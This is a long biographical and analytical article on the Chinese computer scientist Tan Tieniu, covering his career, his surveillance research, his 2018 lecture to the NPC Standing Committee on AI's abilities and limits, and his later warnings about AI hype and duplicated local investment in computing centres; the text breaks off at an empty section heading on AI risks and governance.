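# Tan Tieniu on AI's Abilities, Hype, Security and Governance

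## Who Tan Tieniu is and where he has spoken about AI

Tan Tieniu (谭铁牛) is a Chinese computer scientist and Communist Party official. He works on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that deals with images and video, and much of his research is on machines that recognise people by their irises or the way they walk, among other traits. He is a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) and has held senior posts there, in the central government's office in Hong Kong and at Nanjing University. Since March 2026 he has also chaired the council of the World Data Organization (WDO), a Beijing-based international body on data governance.

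Tan's fullest public statement on AI is a lecture he gave on 26 October 2018 to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature. He covered how AI had developed, what it could and could not yet do, and what China should do next. A full English translation appeared the following month.

### Career and titles

Tan comes from Hunan Province. He earned his first degree, in electronic engineering, from Xi'an Jiaotong University in 1984, then a master's degree in 1986 and a doctorate in 1989 from Imperial College London. According to his official Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) biography, *TAN Tieniu* (2013), he then worked at the University of Reading as a research fellow and later a lecturer. In January 1998 he returned to China as a full professor at the National Laboratory of Pattern Recognition, part of the CAS Institute of Automation. Pattern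 recognition means getting computers to sort images, sounds and other signals into categories.

He directed the laboratory from 1998 to 2013 and the whole institute from 2000 to 2007. The academy gives his title at the institute as Director General, as does *Reflections and Outlook on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Moscow State University's notice for a talk he gave in Russia. His title in a later job in Hong Kong was deputy director.

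According to a CV published by the CAS Institute of Automation, Tan became deputy secretary-general of CAS in May 2007, stepped down as director of the institute that September, and became vice-president of the academy in October 2015. In December 2016 he left that post to become a deputy director of the central government's Liaison Office in Hong Kong, a position with the rank of vice-minister.

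The byline on the English translation of the 2018 lecture describes Tan as Deputy Secretary-General of CAS, but according to the institute's dates he had left that job three years earlier. The byline matches the opening words of the academy's 2013 biography almost exactly, so someone most likely copied an old title. Hong Kong institutions were already using his new title. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Visit of Deputy Director of Liaison Office of the Central People's Government* (2017), a notice from that January, describes him as a former vice-president of the academy.

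According to the institute's CV, he remained a professor and doctoral supervisor there after the move, and headed its Center for Research on Intelligent Perception and Computing. He did not hold a management position at CAS while in his Hong Kong post. When he addressed the legislators in October 2018, he was both a serving government official and the head of a research centre in Beijing.

Tan left Hong Kong for Nanjing University, where in September 2022 he became Party secretary, the senior Communist Party official on campus. English-language notices translate the title as "Chair of Nanjing University CPC Council". Some biographical accounts end that appointment in March 2026, the month in which the WDO's founding assembly elected him as the first chairman of its council. But Nanjing University still called him secretary on 30 April, when it reported a trip he led to Hong Kong. That report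 is listed as Lingnan University's *谭铁牛书记率团访问香港 深化拓展对港科教合作 Lingnan receives the Nanjing University delegation* (2026). The academy reprinted a Nanjing University report with the same title in August. He seems to have held both posts for at least some months.

### Research on biometrics and surveillance

Tan's CV lists his research areas as biometric recognition (identifying people from measurements of their bodies or behaviour), intelligent video surveillance, and the understanding and security of network data. His books include one on identifying people by their gait and another on intelligent visual surveillance, and he was the founding chair of an international workshop on visual surveillance run by the IEEE, the engineering society. In 2008 he won first prize in an international contest for software that picks out the iris in an image of an eye. By 2023 he had more than 600 papers and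 100 patents, and had received the King-Sun Fu Prize, the most prestigious award of the International Association for Pattern Recognition.

The Chinese state funded much of this work. Between January 2012 and August 2016, Tan led a national project on processing "social sensing data" for public security, and a companion project to build a shared platform and a system for testing the methods. Social sensing data usually means the traces of people's activity that cameras, phones and online services pick up. From January 2015 to June 2020, he led another national project, on equipment for capturing several biometric traits at once in complex scenes. That project was under way when he spoke to the NPC Standing Committee. Two of his government prizes, from 2008 and 2011, were for video surveillance technology.

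Tan's CV lists project titles and dates but no budgets, and it does not name any police force or agency that used the results. It is fair to call him a leading surveillance researcher with state funding, but linking his work to a particular police system would require other evidence.

Tan drew on his own field in the lecture. According to the English text, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018), he told the legislators that demand for practical applications drives innovation, and he gave security monitoring and identity recognition as two recent examples. He was speaking from experience and as someone whose research had benefited from that demand.

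### The legislature and the purpose of the lecture

CAS honours leading scientists by electing them as members, known as academicians. Tan has been one since 2013. CAS also employs researchers at its own institutes, which numbered 104 at the end of 2012.

The NPC meets in full once a year, in March. Its Standing Committee, a much smaller body, meets roughly every two months and passes most laws. According to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China's *Deconstructing the 2022 NPC* (2022), even a bill that goes to the full congress gets there only after the committee has reviewed it several times and the Party leadership has given instructions on its key provisions, and by then there is little room for substantial change. The Standing Committee is therefore a good place to start for anyone who wants Chinese lawmakers to understand AI.

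The March meeting coincides with that of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), an advisory body whose members include scientists, business people and other public figures. The two meetings together are known as the Two Sessions. NPC deputies can submit motions and suggestions, and CPPCC members can submit proposals. AI is now a regular subject. According to Xinhua's *'AI Plus' discussions add futuristic vibes to political gatherings* (2025), many members of both bodies offered ideas that year on the government's plan to spread AI through the economy.

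After a regular session, the committee's members stay on for a special lecture, in which an expert briefs them on a subject they may have to legislate about. No one proposes a bill or votes at these lectures. China Daily's *Top legislator urges NPC Standing Committee members to improve competency via study* reports that Li Zhanshu, who then chaired the committee, used one of them to tell members to become more competent through study. Tan's lecture was the seventh in the series for the 13th NPC Standing Committee. Its date comes from *CHINA-INTERNAL*, a short notice from CCAS, an Indian research centre on China.

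Tan opened with President Xi Jinping's statements on AI, including a letter Xi had sent to a conference in Shanghai five weeks earlier, and presented AI as part of making China a global power in science and technology. He then described AI's history in six stages, drew lessons from it, assessed the field's current state, and closed with China's weaknesses and his recommendations. The text is partly a scientific survey and partly a policy brief from one official to others, and its political passages are standard for that setting.

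There is no good evidence that Tan's lecture caused the legislative work that followed, though the timing is suggestive. Within days of the lecture, the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, held its own study session on AI. Gao Wen of Peking University, not Tan, lectured there, according to the introduction to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). Then on 24 November the leaders of the NPC Standing Committee met to discuss AI legislation and told the NPC's committees to start research on the legal issues as soon as possible. But according to Xinhua's *Senior legislators discuss legislative work to foster, regulate AI development* (2018), they credited a speech by Xi with setting the direction.

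### No known seat in the legislature

Tan's official biographies do not indicate that he has been a legislator, though where he spoke might suggest it. The academy, the Institute of Automation and Moscow State University all list his offices, and none mentions a term as an NPC deputy or CPPCC member. No motion, suggestion or proposal on AI in his name has been found either.

He was, however, a delegate to four consecutive national congresses of the Communist Party, from the 16th in 2002 to the 19th in 2017. The Party congress is easy to confuse with the NPC in English, but it meets every five years to choose the Party's leadership and set its direction, and it does not pass laws.

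These sources may be incomplete for recent years. The institute's CV stops with his Hong Kong post, and the Moscow biography, from October 2023, is only three short paragraphs long. Both could have left out any seat he held in the NPC or CPPCC term that began in March 2023.

For Tan, the only proposals on record are the advice he gave in lectures. His colleague Zhou Zhihua, a vice-president of Nanjing University and also an academician, sits in the CPPCC, and his proposals can be compared with what the government did. At the 2025 Two Sessions, Zhou called for faster legislation on AI-generated content, Modern Express (2026) reported. That September, China began requiring labels on text, images, audio and video made with AI, though Zhou declined to take credit.

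### US sanctions

On 16 July 2021 the US government imposed sanctions on Tan under Executive Order 13936, which President Trump had signed a year earlier in response to Beijing's national security law for Hong Kong. Tan was one of seven deputy directors of the Liaison Office it sanctioned that day. The sanctions freeze any assets he has under US jurisdiction and generally bar Americans from doing business with him. He still appears on the US Treasury's list in OpenSanctions, a database that combines official sanctions lists, and on the US government's list of people excluded from federal contracts.

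The order concerns Hong Kong's autonomy. The United States sanctioned Tan because of his government post, not over surveillance or AI.

The Chinese government promised a strong response. A week later its foreign ministry announced its own sanctions on Wilbur Ross, a former US commerce secretary, and six other American individuals and organisations.

### Main statements on AI

Only the 2018 lecture survives in full. The later talks are known from notices, programmes and other people's summaries, which are reliable enough on when and where he spoke but give little of his reasoning. The list of dated talks below is also incomplete. For example, it does not include Tan's warning against duplicated investment in AI.

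- 26 October 2018, Beijing. Special lecture to the NPC Standing Committee. The full text is available in Chinese and in English translation.
- 27 October 2023, Moscow. "Reflections and Outlook on Artificial Intelligence", a talk at Moscow State University scheduled for an hour and a half. The university's notice has the title and a biography but no text.
- 30 June 2025, online. Opening lecture for students from universities in Jiangsu, Hong Kong and Macau. The programme, Hong Kong Baptist University's *AI 无界·智创未来* (2025), marks his slot as provisional, so he may not have spoken. No text is available.
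- Spring 2026. Interview with the state broadcaster CCTV about the launch of the WDO on 30 March. A summary is in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *CAS Member TAN Tieniu Elected as the First Chairman of the Council* (2026). He described the current AI boom as driven above all by data.
- 11 August 2026, Beijing. Lecture on AI trends and Chinese modernisation to the Ministry of Water Resources, with the minister, Li Guoying, in the audience. The summary in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *TAN Tieniu Delivers Academic Lecture at Ministry of Water Resources* (2026) lists his topics, and mentions a discussion afterwards of AI in disaster prevention, but gives none of his arguments.
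- 4 November 2026, Wuzhen. Remarks as WDO chairman to a data governance forum at the World Internet Conference. The Xinhua reporter 高 (2026), in *世界数据组织与DONA基金会签署合作谅解备忘录*, paraphrased them in a few lines. They concern the WDO's new branches and data infrastructure, and do not mention AI.

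## What he says AI can and cannot do

Tan distinguishes between specialised and general AI. Specialised AI does one well-defined task, such as playing Go or matching faces. General AI would see, reason, learn and plan across many domains, as a person can. In 2018 he told the legislators that specialised AI had made major breakthroughs and that general AI was still in its starting phase. He said the same about general AI to new students at Nanjing University in September 2025, although by then he also called large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a breakthrough.

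The 2018 assessment was accurate for its time. AI has since overcome some of the limits he described, most clearly weak reasoning and the need for hand-labeled data. Reliability, interpretability and work in the physical world are still hard.

### Why specialised AI succeeds

Tan argued that specialised systems do well because their tasks are easy to define. Each system has a single job, with clear requirements and limits on where it applies. People already know a lot about the domain, and the problem is relatively simple to model. Go fits this description because the rules never change, both players see the whole board, and every game has a winner.

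Tan said AI could beat people in tests of a single ability. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had defeated the human champion at Go. Other programs did better than people at recognising faces and at sorting images on a large scale, both close to Tan's own research. Speech recognition had an error rate of 5.1%, which he said was as good as a professional stenographer's, and AI systems diagnosed skin cancer as well as doctors.

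He gave no sources for these results. Microsoft had announced the 5.1% rate in 2017, for a standard set of recorded telephone conversations. A program that does well on those recordings may do much worse with a strong dialect or in a noisy room, so even his best examples show only how well programs perform under test conditions.

Tan credited the successes to statistical learning, in which a program learns patterns from many examples, so nobody has to write out the rules. He named deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers; reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good outcomes; and adversarial learning, in which programs improve by competing with each other.

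### Why general AI was a long way off

Tan's standard for general AI was the human brain. A person can generalize from a single case, and the same brain handles seeing, hearing, judging, reasoning, learning, planning and design. A complete AI system would have to do the same. Tan defined general AI by its abilities and did not say that it must be conscious.

Tan used a three-phase scheme from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to show how far the field had come. In the first phase, people write rules for the machine, and in the second, the machine learns statistical patterns from data. Tan called the third phase "autonomous intelligence", though his translators note that DARPA's own term is "contextual adaptive intelligence". These differ, since a system can work for hours without supervision and still adapt badly to an unfamiliar situation. Tan placed the AI of 2018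 in the second phase.

He said systems in that phase had made significant progress in perception and learning but were very weak at abstraction and reasoning. For example, a face recognition program can find one traveller among millions of photographs but cannot work out why she was at the station.

Tan did not explain why statistical learning would be bad at reasoning, or consider whether more data and larger networks might fix the problem. He seems to have expected the field to need something new, as he spoke of preparations for "post–deep learning" theory. He also predicted that AI would draw on biology, neuroscience and psychology by turning the brain's mechanisms into models computers can run.

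He summed up the state of AI in four contrasts. It had intelligence but not wisdom, IQ but not emotional intelligence, and specialised talents but not all-round genius, and it could "compute" but not "calculate". The contrast between computing and calculating is a play on words in Chinese, where *jisuan* means to compute and *suanji*, the same two characters in reverse, means to scheme or plot.

### Usable but not yet useful

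Tan told the committee that AI had gone from "unusable" to "usable", but that bottlenecks still kept it from being truly useful. He listed data, energy consumption, generalisation, interpretability, reliability and security. Generalisation means handling cases unlike the training examples, and interpretability means people can tell why a system gave its answer. He did not rank these problems or quantify them.

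The limitation he explained most fully was the amount of human work involved. People had to design the neural networks, choose where to apply them, and collect and label large amounts of training data, and users then had to adapt to the result. Tan described the AI of the day as "human labor + intelligence", a pun on the Chinese word for "artificial" in "artificial intelligence", which also means manual labour. He saw two signs of change. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, had learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, and Google's AutoML automated part of the design of machine learning systems.

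He also warned the legislators about beliefs that he considered mistaken or too optimistic:

- AI is simply machine learning, or deep learning.
- AI and human intelligence are in a zero-sum game.
- AI has already reached the level of a five-year-old child.
- AI is about to surpass human intelligence completely.
- Within 30 years robots will rule the world and people will be their slaves.
- General AI will arrive very quickly.
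- A robot can do anything as long as someone gives it the command.

Tan's own forecast was vaguer and included no date. He called the move from specialised to general AI an "inevitable trend" and said that general intelligence "in any real environment" would need medium- and long-term work on theory and technology.

### What he said after large language models arrived

Tan gave his Moscow talk eleven months after ChatGPT's release. The talk's title would have suited a reassessment, but Moscow State University's notice does not indicate whether he made one.

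In early 2024 Nanjing University became the first in China to make an AI module compulsory for students in all departments, according to Times Higher Education's *University launches compulsory artificial intelligence module* (2024). Tan gave the opening lecture that September to more than 4,000 first-year students. Wang and Zhang (2024) report in *NJU launches Artificial Intelligence General Education Core Courses* that he covered generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, but they do not mention any limits he saw in it.

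He opened the course again on 24 September 2025, under the same title, "Basic Concepts and Development Trends in Artificial Intelligence". About 10,000 new undergraduates and postgraduates attended, many by live broadcast. *它山之石资料汇编* (2025), a news digest from Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefly summarises Nanjing University's own report of the lecture. Tan told the students that specialised AI was maturing and that large models had achieved a breakthrough, but that general AI was still at its starting stage. He said its problems were much knowledge, little wisdom, no strategy and a lack of feeling (*duo zhi, shao zhi, wu mou, que qing*).

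These four phrases closely follow his 2018 contrasts. Both lists include wisdom and feeling, and "no strategy" is close to his earlier remark that AI cannot scheme. The remaining item changed from his 2018 statement that AI had specialised talents but no all-round genius to his 2025 statement that it knew a great deal.

His forecast may have changed as well. In 2018 he expected AI to move from specialised to general, and he used "general AI", "strong AI" and "multi-domain intelligence" to mean the same thing. In 2025 he told the students that one trend was a move from specialised to "multi-use" AI (*duoyong*, rather than *tongyong*, "general"). If Xi'an Jiaotong University reported his wording correctly, he had allowed for systems that are useful for many things without being general. This reading is tentative because it depends on one word in a second-hand summary, but such a change would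 be a sensible response to language models.

So Tan revised his view of what existing systems could do but kept his verdict on general AI. His latest available judgement of AI's capabilities is from the September 2025 lecture, since the summaries of his 2026 talks do not include one.

### The 2018 claims against AI in late 2026

When Tan said that general AI was in its starting phase and that AI reasoned very weakly, he was describing the systems of 2018. Later progress can show whether those descriptions still apply, though not that they were false at the time, and whether he was right about what would have to change.

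AI has moved furthest from Tan's description in reasoning. AI systems have now found proofs for mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Each step of a proof must follow from the ones before it, and finding a new proof usually takes abstraction too. These systems are still neural networks that learn statistically, so the weakness Tan saw came from the systems of the time and was not inherent in statistical learning.

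This also counts against the route he expected, because language models improved mainly through more data, more computing power and further training, with little direct help from brain science. But China also puts significant resources into other paths to general AI, according to *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The report argues that relying on a single research paradigm is risky because language models may have limits that more investment cannot remove. On that view, Tan's interest in new theory still makes sense as insurance, even though deep learning has gone much further than he suggested it would.

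The manual labour he described has also shrunk. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which nobody has to label. People still choose the data, rate answers and check results, but they no longer have to build a separate system for each task.

*Hello, AI* (2026), an introductory AI textbook from 上海交通大学 (Shanghai Jiao Tong University), shows how broad a single model's abilities have become. Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the US company Anthropic, produced the text and diagrams on 2 September 2026, the day the model was publicly released. The book has 14 chapters, six special topics, self-tests with answers and a glossary of 110 terms. A second AI model drew the illustrations from Claude's instructions. The book is weak evidence of originality, because introductory textbooks cover familiar ground, but none of the specialised systems Tan listed in 2018 could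 have done all the explaining, planning, diagram drawing and question setting.

Whether such a model counts as a start on general AI depends on the definition. Zhou Zhihua, Tan's colleague at Nanjing, makes consciousness the criterion. In a talk summarised in 江苏省高等教育学会、南京理工大学's *2026年高校人工智能通识教育高质量发展论坛暨师资能力提升研修班会议内容摘编* (2026), a digest of a training course for university teachers, he said that large models outperform people on many tasks but are still statistical models without self-awareness. He distinguishes powerful AI from "strong AI" and holds that greater ability brings a system no closer to the latter, so no test result could refute his position.

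Tan cannot rely on the same defence, because he defined general AI by what it can do. By his own definition, a system that reads images, writes, plans and proves theorems is a good part of the way to general AI, and "starting stage" was already hard to defend for language models in September 2025. The shortcomings he named that year are harder to test than the ones he named in 2018, because researchers can measure reasoning with problems that have known answers but have no agreed measure of wisdom or feeling.

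Tan's verdict holds up better for robots. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, discussed them with reporters in June 2026. In the interview, published by the Chinese technology news site 智东西 as *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), he says that language models already have some generality, and that companies can use current models to run robots for specific jobs, such as moving and gripping objects in a factory. But a robot that copes with any situation needs an internal model of how the physical world behaves, and Huang considers that work to be at an early stage. His view closely matches Tan's distinction between specialised and general AI, and supports Tan's warning that a robot cannot do whatever someone tells it to.

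Huang expects the gap to close soon, and thinks robots could match people at everyday work within two or three years if researchers can solve the problems of physical common sense and energy use. Tan's 2018 list included both energy and data, and Huang also sees data as an unsolved problem for robots. Text was plentiful, but he expects the key data for robots to come from wearable sensors and brain–computer interfaces.

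AI has become more reliable, but reliability is still a problem. The course lecturer, Zhu Yanmin, had to review Claude's textbook before students used it, and the book includes a warning that its details about specific models and products will go out of date. Whitfield Diffie, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, made a more general criticism in his opening speech to the Beijing academy's annual conference in June 2026. He said that current ways of making AI safe, which rely on feedback and correction, do not work well. 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体，图灵奖得主：2050机器智能将主宰世界* (2026) summarises his alternative. Engineers would first write an exact specification, then write the program, then prove mathematically that it meets the specification.

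Diffie expects AI to do much of the proving. If he is right, progress in AI reasoning would also help make AI more reliable. But someone must first specify what to prove. Engineers can state exactly what a sorting program should do, but nobody knows how to do that for a request such as "give this patient good advice". Interpretability is a related problem. A model can write out its reasoning, but that text may not match the process that produced the answer, and researchers can trace only parts of that process inside a large network.

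Tan's list of misconceptions is partly out of date. It is still wrong to equate AI with deep learning, although deep learning now accounts for much more of the AI that the public sees. The comparison with a five-year-old has become useless, because the same technology that proves theorems struggles with physical common sense that a small child has. Tan was right that AI was not "about to" surpass people completely in 2018. Whether AI and human intelligence are in a zero-sum game depends on how people use the technology as well as on what it can do.

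The prediction about robots ruling the world cannot be checked until 2048. Diffie ended his Beijing speech with a similar prediction, that machine intelligence will surpass humans and run the world by 2050. His speech does not prove Tan wrong, because he is only one forecaster, is best known for work outside AI, and said nothing about slavery. But Tan had treated the idea as a popular misunderstanding that scientists should correct, and eight years later Diffie, a Turing Award winner, presented a milder version of it at a major Chinese AI conference.

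## How he explains AI hype and wasteful investment

Tan worried about popular misconceptions of AI because people base investments on them. In the 2018 lecture he argued that exaggerated ideas of what AI can do attract more money and official support than the technology can justify, which harms the field. By September 2025 he was complaining more specifically that Chinese provinces were all building the same AI projects, and he thought they could end up with unused capacity and bad loans.

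Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports him on duplication and, in part, on unused capacity. Whether bad loans have followed is still unclear.

### From AlphaGo to a bubble

Tan's account begins with AlphaGo's four-to-one victory in March 2016 over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. He told the legislators that the public wrongly concluded from it that AI could do anything. Some local governments, companies and venture capital funds then "swarmed like bees" into the industry with unrealistic plans. Some organisations also deliberately hyped AI, or packaged what they were selling as AI, for improper gain.

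He said less about how such a boom ends. His phrase "swarm then disperse in confusion" implies that the crowd leaves once results disappoint, but he did not describe investors pulling out. He said only that every peak has its valley and that AI would take a long time to change industry, transport and medicine. Anyone who invested for a quick profit was therefore likely to be let down.

Tan named no local government or company, put no figure on the waste, and did not tell the legislators how to distinguish healthy investment from a bubble. Elsewhere in the lecture he treated rising investment as good news. He reported that AI companies worldwide had raised $15.2 billion in 2017, 141% more than the year before, and he listed China's position as the largest market for AI investment among the "heartening" signs. He also repeated a McKinsey forecast that AI would add $13 trillion to economic activity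 by 2030.

Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI scientist at Stanford, had raised the same worry after visiting China more than a year earlier. She found what she called "delirium" over the technology, according to Caixin Global's *Leading Stanford Scientist Warns of ‘AI Winter’* (2017). Scholars and investors crowded round her at events, and some asked about the humanlike robots in the television series *Westworld*. She warned that too much enthusiasm could quickly turn to disillusionment and set back the field's long-term development.

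### The six-stage history and Gartner's curve

Tan supported his argument with a history of AI in six stages.

| Period | What happened, in Tan's account |
|---|---|
| 1956 to early 1960s | Early successes, including programs that proved theorems and played checkers |
| 1960s to early 1970s | Researchers set unrealistic goals, failed repeatedly, and the field slumped |
| Early 1970s to mid-1980s | Expert systems, which imitate a specialist's knowledge, found uses in medicine, chemistry and geology |
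| Mid-1980s to mid-1990s | The limits of expert systems became clear and the field slumped again |
| Mid-1990s to 2010 | Steady growth with the internet; IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion |
| 2011 onwards | A boom built on deep learning, large amounts of data and faster chips |

From this he concluded that unrealistic goals had caused several of AI's downturns. The first slump fits this explanation well. After their early results, researchers took on much harder problems. Their programs could not even prove that the sum of two continuous functions is continuous, and machine translation, he said, produced laughable results.

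The second slump supports Tan's conclusion less clearly. He attributed it to technical faults in expert systems, which worked only in narrow domains, lacked common sense, reasoned simplistically and were hard to supply with knowledge. These faults support his conclusion only if people had expected the systems to do more, which is likely, but he did not show it.

He also left out the funding cuts of the first slump, which governments made after critical official reviews of machine translation in the United States in 1966 and of AI research in Britain in 1973. His account of the AlphaGo boom is missing the step in which disappointment leads funders to withdraw, and those cuts would have supplied it.

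Tan said AI's new spring would not have come without the slumps, or "cold winters", before it, and he urged the legislators to tolerate failure. He praised Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on neural networks for 30 years, including long periods when few others believed in them. Hinton's example suggests that a funder who backs only the fashionable method can end up dropping the one that later succeeds.

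Tan explained the AI boom of his own day using the hype cycle, a curve published by the consulting firm Gartner. The curve shows expectations of a new technology rising to a peak, falling into a trough of disillusionment, then recovering to a realistic level as people learn what the technology is good for. Tan placed intelligent robots, expert cognitive assistants, machine learning and autonomous driving in the period of inflated expectations.

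The curve is a weak basis for a forecast because it summarises the judgement of Gartner's analysts and cannot show how deep a trough will be or whether a technology will recover from it. The four technologies developed differently after 2018. Driverless cars arrived years later than their developers had promised, as the curve would suggest. But machine learning produced large language models, which an investor who had left the field in 2018 to avoid the trough would have missed.

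### Why he thought China was exposed

Tan told the legislators that AI in China risked overheating and forming a bubble. According to his figures, the industry had grown faster than the science it is based on, which he called "top-heavy".

| Measure | China | United States | China as a share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 1,040 | 2,039 | 51% |
| High-quality papers | 248 | 1,325 | 19% |
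| Authors of papers | 2,267 | 4,804 | 47% |

China had about half as many companies and authors as the United States but less than a fifth as many high-quality papers. It published more AI papers than any other country, yet ranked 34th for how often other researchers cited them, adjusted for field. No Chinese company made the top ten in a 2018 ranking of AI chip makers.

The company count came from Gartner and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research academy. It counts a five-person start-up the same as Baidu, and it depends on how an AI company is defined. Tan complains about firms that repackage their products as AI, and those firms also add to the total.

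Tan said "we" had found the papers by searching journals and the main AI conferences for keywords such as "deep learning", "brain-like intelligence" and "human-machine games". The keywords he listed do not include computer vision or speech recognition, in which he considered Chinese companies world leaders, so the search may have missed some of China's best work. Papers counted as high quality if they met the Chinese Academy of Sciences' own standard. Tan did not give the years covered or explain how papers with authors in both countries were counted. These choices could not easily explain a gap of five to one, but they make the exact ratio unreliable.

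These figures support Tan's case for spending more on basic research, from which CAS, where he was a senior scientist, stood to gain. They don't measure a bubble. Evidence of one would be share prices far above earnings, or equipment that nobody uses.

The number of companies has since grown to more than 5,000, according to *“人工智能+”加出包罗万象发展生态*, a guide to AI policy published by the state broadcaster CCTV after August 2025. That is nearly five times the 2018 count, if the two counts used similar definitions.

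### The warning against duplicated investment

*PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, quotes a few phrases from Tan's later warning against rushing blindly into AI. He said there was no need for every province and city to build the same things, and that such duplication could bring overcapacity and "a tangle of bad debts".

The Chinese phrase that Fu translates as "blindly rushing" describes a crowd that rushes in together and then scatters, which closely matches the "swarm then disperse" of 2018. Tan's concern had shifted since then from the healthy development of AI to public finances. The shift makes sense if he had data centres in mind, because a local government that borrows to build one still owes the money if no customers come. His wording for the debts is earthy (*yi pigu huaizhang*, roughly "a backside full of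 bad debts"), so he was probably speaking without a script.

It is unclear when and where Tan made this remark. In an article published on 14 November 2025, Fu places it at "the recent Two Sessions", which took place in March, but cites a Sina Finance report of 30 September. Sina may have reprinted an older interview, or Fu may have mistaken the occasion. A search did not turn up the Sina report. Tan has no known seat in either of the bodies that meet at the Two Sessions, which makes them a less likely setting.

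Tan may instead have given the warning in his Nanjing University lecture on 24 September, six days before the Sina report. The summary from Xi'an Jiaotong University does not mention investment, but it is only a few paragraphs long. It is safest to say only that he gave the warning by 30 September 2025.

### Xi's question and Beijing's mixed instructions

In July 2025 Xi Jinping made a similar point at a national conference on cities. He said new projects were always in AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, and asked whether every province should be developing in those directions. Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* (2025) linked the remark to falling prices in China and trade tensions abroad.

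There is no evidence that Xi took the idea from Tan. If Tan spoke in September, he was repeating a point Xi had already made in public. If he spoke in March, he made the point before Xi but still did not originate it. Fu also quotes Robin Li, the head of Baidu, who in November 2023 called the repeated development of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products are built) a tremendous waste of social resources.

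Other officials took up Xi's point. On 29 August Zhang Kailin of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, promised to avoid "disorderly competition" and a "follow-the-crowd" approach (Fortune, 2025). In November Vice Premier He Lifeng told provincial governments to stop duplicating high-tech projects, according to *China's vice premier warns of wasteful overlap in drive for tech leadership* (Li, 2025).

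But Beijing was also pushing the provinces to adopt AI. Three days before Zhang spoke, China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), had released its "AI+" policy for spreading AI through the economy, addressed to every provincial government. The planning agency urged caution but also promised to expand computing capacity, Nurmamat reported in *China doubles down on AI*. In its March 2026 work report, the government called for very large AI computing clusters, according to the Shanghai newspaper 新民晚报 (2026).

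Local officials can reasonably read all this as an instruction to build. The Party secretary of Guangxi, a region with little AI industry, said it "cannot be absent" from the sector. On 31 July 2026, a year after Xi's question, Chongqing issued its AI plan to 2030, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). The plan includes the approved language about suiting development to local conditions, but it also sets a 2030 target of more than 250 billion yuan for the city's core "intelligent economy" industry. That is about a quarter of the 1 trillion yuan that the 2017 national plan set as the 2030 target for China's core AI industry, though the two categories may differ.

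### Idle centres and scarce computing power

Computing centres are the most direct test of Tan's warning. These are data centres filled with AI chips, and many belong to local governments or state-owned companies. Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024), drawing on investigations by Chinese media, reported that China had too many of them by September 2024. Operators had overestimated demand and lacked the skills to run complex AI work. China planned 50 such centres by 2025, but by one estimate 70 were already under construction.

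The problem remained a year later. 中国信息通信研究院's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025) found that use varied widely between centres, and that those built by local governments and state-owned platforms in particular needed to deliver more value. This is good evidence for Tan, because the academy (CAICT), which is also the source of his company count, is a state body with little reason to exaggerate the failings of state projects. But use could vary widely whether the average was high or low.

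Over the same period, suppliers of AI hardware did well. Foxconn Industrial Internet's revenue from AI servers rose by more than 60% in the second quarter of 2025, according to *“AI+”全面提速*, a report on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. Such revenue rises when customers buy machines, whether the buyer is a province that overbuilds or a company with real work to run.

In October 2026, Qian Depei, a CAS academician, told a conference in Wuhan that demand for computing power was rising explosively (China Science Daily, *多位院士齐聚光谷，探讨人工智能前沿技术*, 2026). He said that training a model with ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, takes about 68 times as much computing.

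Some centres can sit idle during a shortage because centres are not interchangeable. 中国信息通信研究院 explains that training a large foundation model requires a cluster of around 10,000 high-end chips, with capacity measured in exaflops (billions of billions of calculations per second). A centre with about a tenth of an exaflop can train small models or run finished ones. Ten provinces that each build a small centre may together match the capacity of one large cluster and still be unable to train a leading model. So rising demand does not refute Tan, and by his reasoning it would favour a few large sites over many small ones. Qian proposes a national network that links centres and lets users share them, which could use some of the idle capacity.

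There is much less evidence on debt. Neither CAICT nor the press reports show how much local governments borrowed for these centres or how many of the loans have gone bad.

### The case for local competition

China's electric car and solar industries are the obvious counterexample to Tan. Many local governments backed rival producers in both industries, and both now lead the world. A commentary on Huanqiu, *别再搞一哄而上的“人工智能+”*, accepts that industries need scale and that new technologies need plenty of resources early on. It still agrees with Tan, arguing that unplanned investment and oversupply created waste that slowed both industries' progress.

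Supporters of competition can reply that nobody knew in advance which companies would succeed. A planner who had allowed only a few provinces to make electric cars might have chosen the wrong ones. The same uncertainty applies to AI, and Tan's own advice to tolerate failure fits this argument. In Huanqiu's *财经三人谈*, a discussion of the AI bubble, Yang Delong notes that most technology stocks vanished after the dot-com crash but that the few survivors became large companies.

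This works only if the losers are allowed to fail. China Policy's *state innovation fund*, a note on a state investor who considered AI firms overvalued, observes that officials' incentive to compete with other regions leads to duplication. It suggests that AI may be different because of private investors, who raise the risk of a bubble but have less reason than local governments to protect failing local firms. The industry may therefore consolidate better once the frenzy ends.

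The argument for competition is therefore stronger for AI companies than for publicly owned computing centres. Rival companies try different ideas, and private investors bear much of the loss when one fails. People learn little more from building ten similar data centres than from building one, and the public pays for those that stand empty. A province also cannot simply wait for demand to catch up, because AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years, whereas the fibre-optic cable left over from the dot-com boom stayed useful for decades.

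## His views on AI risks, law and international governance

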